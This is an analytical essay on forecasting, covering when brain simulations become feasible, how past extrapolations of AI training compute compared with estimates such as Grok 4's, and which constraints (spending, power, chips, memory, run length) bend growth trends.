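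The spacing of the dates suggests that computer speed isn't the main constraint. A marmoset has about 600 million neurons, nearly nine times as many as a mouse. Since 2008, the fastest supercomputers have taken a little over five years to speed up by that factor, but Igarashi's dates for the two brains are ten years apart. If the number of simulated neurons kept growing at that slower pace, a simulation of the human brain would follow in the late 2060s. But two dates are a weak basis for a trend, and Igarashi gave no year for the human brain.

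His forecast is for a simulation at the level of cells, which falls short of emulating a particular mouse. *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, asked when a mouse would first be emulated. The median answer was 2065, and the median respondent was 90 per cent confident that it would happen by 2095. For a human, the median was 2125, with a range from 2075 (10 per cent confidence) to 2200 (90 per cent). Respondents had to choose from a short list of years, so the exact dates mean little. The dates for the mouse brain are thus 2009 for a network of its size, 2034 for a cellular simulation and 2065 for an emulation.

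### Why biological data set the date

A simulation that needs several inputs has to wait for the slowest of them:

date = latest of (computing, cell types, wiring, activity recordings)

When one missing input is holding up a brain simulation, faster progress in the others makes no difference. For example, a computer ten times as fast doesn't help a team that is waiting for a wiring map, unless it also speeds up the mapping.

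For the same reason, a forecast based on one input will tend to be too early even if the forecaster is right about that input. If each of four inputs independently has an even chance of being ready by 2040, the chance that all four will be ready is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. For an even chance of having all four, each would need an 84 per cent chance. The inputs are not actually independent, since money and better computers help with all of them, but the forecast will still tend to be too early unless all four are always ready at the same time.

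The best evidence that computing power is not the main thing delaying brain simulation comes from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. Scaled down by number of neurons, the roadmap's detailed electrical model would need about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s to simulate the worm. Nvidia's V100 graphics chip, introduced in 2017, has a peak speed four times that. Yet the neuroscientists in the survey gave a median date of 2045 for emulating the worm.

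The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that simulations combining the worm's neurons, body and surroundings now reproduce basic behaviours. Models of the larval zebrafish predict how its brain holds the eyes in position, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* adds that models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce known activity in its circuits. Researchers have wiring maps for these small animals and, in some cases, recordings from much of the brain. Comparable recordings from mammals are largely unavailable, so the report recommends starting with small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's function from its structure.

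Sandberg and Bostrom had thought the most likely bottlenecks were computing power for real-time simulation and money for large scanning facilities. They recognised that somebody would have to infer how neurons and synapses function from scans of their structure, but expected "a research push" to solve the problem. A scan of dead tissue shows a synapse's location and size, but doesn't directly record how strongly the synapse acts or how it changes with experience. A model that gets these wrong could behave quite differently from the original brain.

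Computing still limits simulations of larger brains, and the report's launch post lists memory capacity among the main hardware limits at the scale of a mammal's brain. Memory is a stricter limit than speed, because researchers can wait for a slow computer. On paper, LineShine has enough memory for detailed electrical models, with about 13,000 terabytes compared with the roadmap's figure of 10,000, but its LINPACK speed is 4,500 times too low to run them in real time.

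Progress in biology can also speed up. Anton Arkhipov, one of the scientists behind the mouse cortex simulation, said in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that methods for measuring gene activity and electrical properties in single cells had improved by orders of magnitude in two decades. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes a complete wiring map of a mouse brain as within reach and a human one as a more distant goal. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, a human map made with an electron microscope takes up about a billion terabytes after compression, over 80,000 times as much data as the HyperMillennium simulation of the universe saved. To collect that data, a laboratory would have to scan a whole human brain in thin slices.

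## How have extrapolations of AI training compute fared?

The best-known extrapolation of AI training compute, made in 2018, was about 55,000 times too high by 2025. A more careful one from 2022 was too low. Critics who calculated when developers would run out of money were right that the fastest growth couldn't last, but it had already ended for other reasons.

### Counting the operations in a training run

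If a developer publishes enough about a model, anyone can count the operations that went into training it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the program does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in all:

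6 × 1.75 × 10^11 parameters × 3 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware and the running time. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies both methods to AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 started the current boom in AI. Counting operations gives 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP, because AlexNet processed 1.2 million images 90 times, at 4.5 billion operations per image. Its developers trained it on two graphics chips for five or six days, which gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP at 33 per cent utilisation. The two methods don't always agree this closely, and OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

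For many recent models, outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It plots scores against training compute for models whose compute it knows, fits a curve for each test, and reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. The method doesn't work for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because this extra computation during the test raises their scores.

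Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an estimate "confident" if it could be off by a factor of three, "likely" if by a factor of ten and "speculative" if by a factor of 30. If training compute grows fivefold a year, errors of these sizes shift a model's place on the trend by about eight months, 17 months and two years respectively.

Estimates can also change a lot after publication. An older table from Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A more recent copy of Epoch's data, on the dashboard *Power & grid demand*, gives 10^26.6, or 4 × 10^26, six times as much. A forecaster who started a trend line from GPT-4.5 would have had to move every date by more than a year.

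### The line from 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then researchers at OpenAI, estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems. The largest, AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The trend across the 15 systems was a doubling every 3.4 months, though their original text, which AI Impacts quotes, gave 3.5 months. Doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period.

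Most of this growth came from using more chips. Until 2014 most of the systems trained on one to eight graphics chips, and by 2016 large projects were using 10 to 100. New methods then let developers split the work among many more. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years", because the largest runs still used hardware that cost only a few million dollars. It also warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was bolder, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for another five years.

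AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, 93 months later. Extending the line to that date gives

93 / 3.4 = 27.4 doublings

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^27.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^31 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the extrapolation was too high by 4.7 orders of magnitude. With the original doubling time of 3.5 months, it would have been too high by 4.5 orders. The record doubled about every eight months between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4.

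Part of the gap comes from starting the extrapolation at AlphaGo Zero, whose training run was unusually large for its time. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for a research centre at Georgetown University, used a trend line with the same slope but about 50 times lower. The table compares both lines with what happened.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Line from AlphaGo Zero | Lohn and Musser's line |
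|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^29 |

The lower line is still 1,000 times too high for 2025. Starting the extrapolation from the line instead of the record would have removed less than two of the 4.7 orders of magnitude of error, and the rest comes from the wrong slope.

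The trend line extended from AlphaGo Zero reaches Grok 4's training compute in early 2021, four and a half years too soon. That is a large error, since the line predicted a wait of just over three years. With five years of data, the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of 1.2 years if the record is as noisy as transistor costs, and 2.2 years if it is as noisy as the supercomputer record.

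Growth in training compute slowed almost as soon as OpenAI published its analysis, and even GPT-3 in 2020 did not use much more than AlphaGo Zero. The five-year period Brockman gave ended in mid-2023. By then, the lower line was at 80 times GPT-4's training compute, and the higher line was at more than 4,000 times.

### When would the money run out?

The researcher Ryan Carey wrote about the trend within two months and doubted that anyone could pay for it much longer. His argument in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) required three numbers: the cost of the largest project, how fast that cost was growing, and the most anyone would spend.

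He put the whole AlphaGo Zero project at about $10 million. Training compute was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every four to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. For a private company he set the limit at $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. That is 3.3 orders of magnitude above $10 million, so

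3.3 × 1.1 ≈ 3.7 years

3.3 × 1.4 ≈ 4.6 years

Private companies would therefore have to abandon the trend in 2022 or early 2023. A government willing to spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US output, could continue it for another year or so. A thousandfold improvement in hardware would add three to four years, so Carey gave an overall range of 3.5 to 10 years.

Carey presented these as upper limits and said the trend might end sooner, which it did. Spending never got near his $20 billion limit for a private company. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about a fortieth of that. Carey was right that the trend could not last, but his calculation could not predict that growth would slow within months.

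The $20 billion limit now looks too low as well. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI company Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that didn't go to a single training run, but a company with such a budget could spend $20 billion on one if it expected a large enough return. If the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will pass $20 billion in 2028 or 2029.

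Carey also asked what the trend would make possible before it ended. One of his milestones was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of the estimates he used, that is

10^18 FLOP/s × 18 years ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Carey expected the largest training run to pass the median estimate of the brain's compute requirement within three and a half years if the trend held. The record came close in July 2025, with Grok 4. He had suggested that a run of this size might, very roughly, be enough for adult human intelligence if the learning algorithm was as efficient as a brain. But the estimates spanned more than 11 orders of magnitude, so passing the median is weak evidence of what an AI model should be able to do.

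Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar argument in January 2022, using the advertised price of Google's AI chips. On their trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. By October 2022, the cost would pass $3.5 billion, the price of the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory in California. By October 2024, it would take up a larger share of US GDP than the Apollo programme did in a year, and in June 2026 it would exceed US GDP.

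If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date when a training run would cost as much as US economic output would slip only to May 2027, because the trend is so steep. Lohn and Musser also estimated that by December 2025 a single run on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they thought, that date would slip by only a year.

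They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, "if it hasn't done so already". They were right, but it had broken well before they wrote. By their own figures, GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 19 doublings in about seven and a half years, or one every 4.7 months, so the 3.4-month doubling did not continue "more or less uninterrupted" between the two models, as they say it did.

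Their expectations for the following years were less accurate. They thought training compute would keep growing, but that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, a doubling every six months for five years, which is slower than the 2018 trend but still fast.

They also had doubts about coordinating so many chips, which they called arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their example, a 530-billion-parameter model, ran on 4,480 chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took the equivalent of 246 million hours on one H100 chip. That would be more than six years on 4,480 H100s, so developers must have learned to coordinate far more chips.

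One of their illustrations came surprisingly close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4. They calculated that training a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The real GPT-4 came out 14 months later, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The illustration's parameter count was an assumption, however, and OpenAI has never published the actual number.

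### The corrected trend was too slow

A month after Lohn and Musser's report, Sevilla and colleagues published a new analysis of 123 systems instead of 15. In their trends, training compute doubled about every six months for all models since 2010 and every 9.9 months for the large ones.

They thought OpenAI had found a much shorter doubling time because it fitted one trend to a small sample that mixed ordinary and very large projects. A rough calculation supports this. At the ordinary doubling time of 5.7 months, compute would have grown about 1,500-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. It actually grew 300,000-fold, which is 200 times more. A single jump from the ordinary trend to the trend for large projects, which started two to three orders of magnitude higher, would explain the difference. A company can make such a jump once, by deciding to spend much more on a project,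 but extending OpenAI's trend in effect meant assuming that companies would keep making such jumps.

This described the past better, but the trend for large models gave a poor forecast. The trend was at 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. Doubling every 9.9 months, it would take 9.3 doublings to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in late 2029. Grok 4 used that much compute more than four years earlier. The 2018 trend had missed by about as much, but by predicting growth that was too fast.

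| Trend | Date for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months | Early 2021 |
| Large models in 2022, doubling every 9.9 months | Late 2029 |
| The same starting point, doubling every six months | Autumn 2026 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |

Some of the error comes from comparing the largest run with a line through all large models, since the largest run should be ahead of that line. The confidence interval does not explain the rest, because even the shortest doubling time it allowed, 7.7 months, gives a date of early 2028. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that they had only 16 large models and that the slower growth might be noise. A forecast using their six-month doubling time instead would have been wrong by little more than a year.

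They also could not have known how much demand for AI was about to rise. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in 2023 the computing power the industry added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 2022 Epoch AI was asking when the doubling time for training compute would return from six months to the roughly 20 months that was normal before 2010. As of November 2026 it had not returned to that slower pace.

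### Forecasts that started from a budget

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra forecast how much developers would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, instead of extending the record of training compute. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes this way of splitting the problem, with progress in algorithms as a third part.

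According to Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), which drew on Cotra's data, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the largest runs cost a few million dollars. Cotra expected the amount of computing per dollar to double every two and a half years, and thought someone would be willing to spend $1 billion on a single run by 2025. Together these give

$10^9 × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

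Cotra's forecast is within about 20 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4, much closer than either trend line. Two errors partly cancelled out, as Grok 4 cost about half what Cotra expected for the largest run, but each dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP, two and a half times her figure. One good result with offsetting errors doesn't prove that the method is reliable. Its advantage over extending the record is that a forecaster can check each assumption separately and correct the one that turns out wrong.

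Dewey used the same approach to forecast the next 20 to 50 years. He assumed budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and 10^19 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, which put the largest future runs at 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP. It is too early to judge the upper end. The lower end is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the record grew fivefold a year from July 2025, it would reach that level in 2027, only six years after Dewey wrote.

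The price of computing has also fallen at close to the fastest rate Dewey considered, tenfold every five years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, or tenfold in just under six years. Dewey noted in 2022 that his estimates already felt out of date, because developers had found they got better results by using additional computing for more training data instead of larger models.

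### The record since Grok 4

On 5 November 2026 Epoch AI reported that training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier page gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to 12 leading models since AlexNet and finds 3.5-fold growth a year. The difference matters even for fairly near dates, since after nine years the faster rate gives a training run 25 times as large as the slower rate does.

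Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have put the record at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. No published estimate from Epoch AI comes near that. The eight largest runs on the *Power & grid demand* dashboard include no 2026 flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4, but does not tie the figure to a disclosed run. Some outsiders guess that the year's largest models used more than 10^27 FLOP, but no developer has confirmed this.

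Even Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 is partly guesswork, based on what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much more training xAI had done. With 16-bit numbers, 246 million H100-hours could supply at most about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies utilisation of about 57 per cent. That is higher than the usual 30 to 50 per cent, though using numbers with fewer bits for some of the work could explain it.

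A lack of new records could mean that growth has stalled or that developers have stopped publishing the figures. The hardware for a new record already exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If the developer used the whole site and training ran as efficiently as it did for Grok 4, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in a week and finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

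The record for training compute doubled every 5.8 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If Grok 4 still held the record in November 2026, the doubling time since GPT-3 would be 7.3 months. Only the developers have the information a forecaster would need to choose between these figures.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, from August 2025, with less compute than its previous major model, GPT-4.5. On the dashboard's figures, GPT-5 used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-4.5's total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the likely reason. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to give useful answers. Until 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

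Developers then found much better ways to use post-training. Many of them rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance. OpenAI was in a hurry to compete with other companies, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments. GPT-4.5 had also been a disappointment to many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

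Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon account for so much of training compute that tripling it would nearly triple the total. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but there seems to be no public estimate that could show whether the forecast was right.

Even before GPT-5, the largest training run did not always produce the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Fivefold growth a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. The record for training compute rose because a few companies trained much larger models, but some of these, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors.

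### What counts as part of the run?

The usual definition of training compute covers only a model's final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much this leaves out. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and less than 10 per cent of it went to the final runs of released models. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23 and 12 per cent. Most of the rest paid for experiments, data generated by other models, and models that were never released.

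Training compute can therefore fall while the cost of developing a model rises. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5, because OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary harder to draw. A model has to generate many attempts at each problem, and most of this work is inference, which means running the model rather than adjusting its parameters. Chips do this work less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. A developer that moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning will therefore usually record fewer FLOP for the same cost.

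It is also unclear whether a model's total should include the compute used to train another model that produced its training data. If a model as large as GPT-4.5 had written some of GPT-5's training data, including the larger model's training compute would raise GPT-5's total about sevenfold. Forecasters should include that compute, along with the compute used in failed experiments, if they want to know when a company could create a model like GPT-5 from nothing, but not if they want to know when a single computation of a certain size will happen.

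Epoch AI now publishes several broader measures of computing. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference combined. The table shows how long some of these measures would take to grow a thousandfold at their recent rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
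| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 4.3 years |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6 times | 4.5 years |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times | 5.0 years |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 7.5 years |

The rate for AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) covers only one year. It is higher than the rate for chips partly because it includes gains in memory and communication speed as well as arithmetic. The two spending rates are in dollars, so the amount of computing bought has grown faster than spending wherever prices have fallen.

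## Why do growth trends in computing bend, and can the bend be foreseen?

Growth in the largest computations slows when one of the factors driving it stops growing. A forecaster who tracks each factor separately can sometimes predict a slowdown before it appears in the record. This method works less well when growth comes from a source nobody expected, as happened with spending on AI.

### Splitting growth into factors

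A machine's peak speed is the number of its chips times the speed of each, so the total arithmetic in a training run can be split into four factors:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

The number of chips depends on money and price:

number of chips = spending on chips ÷ price of a chip

When factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates in orders of magnitude a year. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured these rates for 57 machines that were among the ten fastest for AI when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The table combines their results with a figure they cite for the length of the largest training runs. They assume utilisation stays at 40 per cent.

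| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 0.20 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.6 times | 0.20 |
| Utilisation | None | 0 |
| Running time | 1.4 times | 0.15 |
| Total | 3.6 times | 0.55 |

If training runs stopped getting longer, total training compute would grow 2.6 times a year, and its doubling time would rise from six and a half months to about nine. If the number of chips stopped growing too, the doubling time would be 18 months. On a logarithmic plot, the line would flatten each time but keep rising.

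Some factors have obvious limits. Utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, so raising it from 40 per cent could add a factor of 2.5 at most, or about nine months of growth at the total rate. Spending has a less definite limit. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, faster than the number of chips, because the cost per chip also rose by nearly 20 per cent a year. Speed per chip rose faster than cost per chip, so computing speed per dollar rose by about a third each year.

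A factor can also stall without immediately affecting the record. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If the machines had stopped improving, developers could have kept up the growth in training compute for nearly two years by using more of their existing capacity.

### When spending reaches a ceiling

Suppose the largest training run cost $500 million in mid-2025, spending on the largest run triples every year, and nobody will ever pay more than $50 billion. Suppose also that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. (These are invented numbers, though not far from recent ones.) Until spending reaches the ceiling, training compute grows by

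log₁₀(3) + log₁₀(1.4) = 0.477 + 0.146 = 0.623 orders of magnitude a year

The ceiling is 100 times the starting cost, so spending reaches it after

log₁₀(100) / 0.477 = 4.2 years

That puts the bend in autumn 2029. From then on only the price of computing improves, so training compute grows by 0.146 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every two years instead of every six months.

The table shows what this does to the date of a run a million times larger than the one in 2025.

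| Most that anyone will pay | Year of the bend | Year of the million-fold run |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 2027 | 2059 |
| $50 billion | 2029 | 2052 |
| $500 billion | 2031 | 2046 |
| No ceiling | None | 2035 |

Without a ceiling on spending, the run in 2035 would cost about $20 trillion, so a single trend line can't be right. But the ceiling is hard to estimate, and an error in it can shift the forecast by years. Raising it tenfold delays the bend by only two years but brings the million-fold run forward by almost seven, because falling computing prices alone would take that long to provide a tenfold increase. Carey used the same kind of calculation to date the end of the 2018 trend in AI training.

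A real ceiling is also unlikely to be this sharp. Buyers become reluctant gradually, so the line would curve over several years, starting before the calculated date.

### Dennard scaling and electricity

For decades, chips became much faster without using more electricity. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 how this was possible. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly

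power = number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the charge each transistor has to move per volt. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30 per cent smaller, its capacitance and voltage also fall by 30 per cent, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses

0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

of its former power. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip as a whole uses the same power and can do 2.8 times as much work.

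This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, transistors don't switch off completely, so they leak current. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinkage leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice as much power and overheats. Manufacturers instead held clock speeds roughly steady and put more processor cores on each chip.

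After Dennard scaling ended, the record speed of supercomputers kept growing at its old rate until 2013, because owners bought more processors, used more electricity and switched to graphics chips. The end of Dennard scaling was a good reason to expect a slowdown, but a poor basis for predicting the year it would start.

AI supercomputers have also become faster by using more electricity. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year, while their speed per watt grew by only 34% a year. If their power supply stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at that rate, their speed would double about every 2.4 years instead of every nine months.

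The difficulty is mostly the time needed to build a power supply. In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI estimated that by then power would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips it ran, so developers who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. But a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, and new power plants in the United States wait an average of five years for a connection to the grid. Gas and solar plants offer a faster alternative because they take less than two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to power its Colossus 2 site in Memphis quickly.

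### Moving data and waiting for results

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached it from memory. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. To use the chip's full speed, a program has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it fetches. AI training can do this because it multiplies large tables of numbers and uses each number many times. Many scientific programs perform less than one operation per byte, so faster arithmetic hardly helps them.

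If arithmetic speeds up faster than memory, utilisation falls and the size of the largest runs grows more slowly than peak speed. However, Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips manufacturers ship has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

Using more chips brings a different problem, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. Some steps in a program have to wait for earlier ones. If they make up a share s of the work, then p processors speed up the program by a factor of

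1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a program's work that has to run in sequence limits how much faster extra processors can make it. If that share is 1 per cent, 1,000 processors make the program 91 times as fast and 10,000 make it 99 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times as fast. The sequential share is often smaller in larger problems, so record runs can still make good use of machines that would barely speed up earlier, smaller simulations.

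AI training also has a sequential part, because the program must finish adjusting the model's parameters after each batch of text before it starts the next. Epoch AI calculated the limit this sets on a run spread over data centres across the United States. Signals would take about 110 milliseconds to make the trips needed for each update, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the largest possible run would be about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, over 100,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each update.

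### Chip manufacturing

Chip factories can have spare capacity while their customers face shortages. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that the two million H100s expected that year would take up only about 5 per cent of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, based on planned expansions of memory production and packaging.

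Better chips can make up for slow growth in the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 20 per cent more powerful.

### Why very long runs lose to later starts

A developer could always make a run larger by extending it. But a run usually keeps the hardware and methods it began with, while a competitor who starts later gets better ones.

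Suppose a developer wants the best possible result by a fixed date. Let d be the length of the run in years, and let g be the rate at which a newly started run improves, expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A longer run has more time but has to start earlier, so

useful work ∝ d × e^(−g × d)

A run that must finish by a fixed date gets the most done when its length in years, d, equals 1/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of the effective computing power available. If the only improvement is that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, g is 0.34 and the best length is three years. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed every eight months, the best length falls to just under nine months. If the budget triples each year as well, it falls to about five months. A run twice as long as the best length gets 26 per cent less done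 by the same date.

Pilz and colleagues note that if training runs kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, the largest would last 16 months in 2030. At that rate they would pass nine months in 2028, so longer runs are likely to stop contributing to the growth of training compute within a few years, whatever happens to money or electricity. If spending stops growing, newly started runs improve more slowly, and longer runs become worthwhile again. In this example the best length would rise from five months to nine, a one-time increase that would make the bend less sharp.

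### Two forecasts built from constraints

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint in 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
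| Chip supply | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Sequential updates | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The lowest limit sets the size of the run, as the slowest input does in brain simulation. Epoch AI expected that limit to be power, followed by chips, but concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible. Its study of constraints therefore supported the trend line, at least for six years.

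The calculation for power shows how much such a conclusion depends on its assumptions. Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024, used a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips four times as efficient, numbers half as long, and runs three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

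Epoch AI expected American data centres to have about 90 gigawatts of power by 2030, with 60 going to other uses. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 and devoted 80 per cent of its share to a single run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, only a little more than the requirement. Less favourable assumptions give 2 gigawatts, and more favourable ones give 45.

The range for power across several sites spans a factor of 100, or 3.3 years of growth at fourfold a year. Under the study's estimates, a power shortage could therefore bend the trend in 2028 or not until 2031. The study also did not consider whether anyone would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons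 they might not.

Pilz and colleagues extended separate trends for speed, chips, power and cost from xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, and asked whether the world could supply what each trend required. They projected that the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. They thought the chips and money were plausible, but doubted that one site could get 9 gigawatts, which is as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected developers to split training between sites instead.

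Such tables look certain, which can hide disagreement about future growth. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. In the invented example with a spending ceiling, growth slows by a similar factor, from 0.623 to 0.146 orders of magnitude a year.

### How the forecasts looked in 2026

Pilz and colleagues' forecast for June 2026 was too low. They predicted that the largest AI data centre would have the computing power of 500,000 H100 chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the largest already matched 760,000 in late May. Colossus 2, shown in the next table, passed a million soon afterwards.

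| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in August 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 1 million |
| Power for the whole site | 600 megawatts | About 1.3 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
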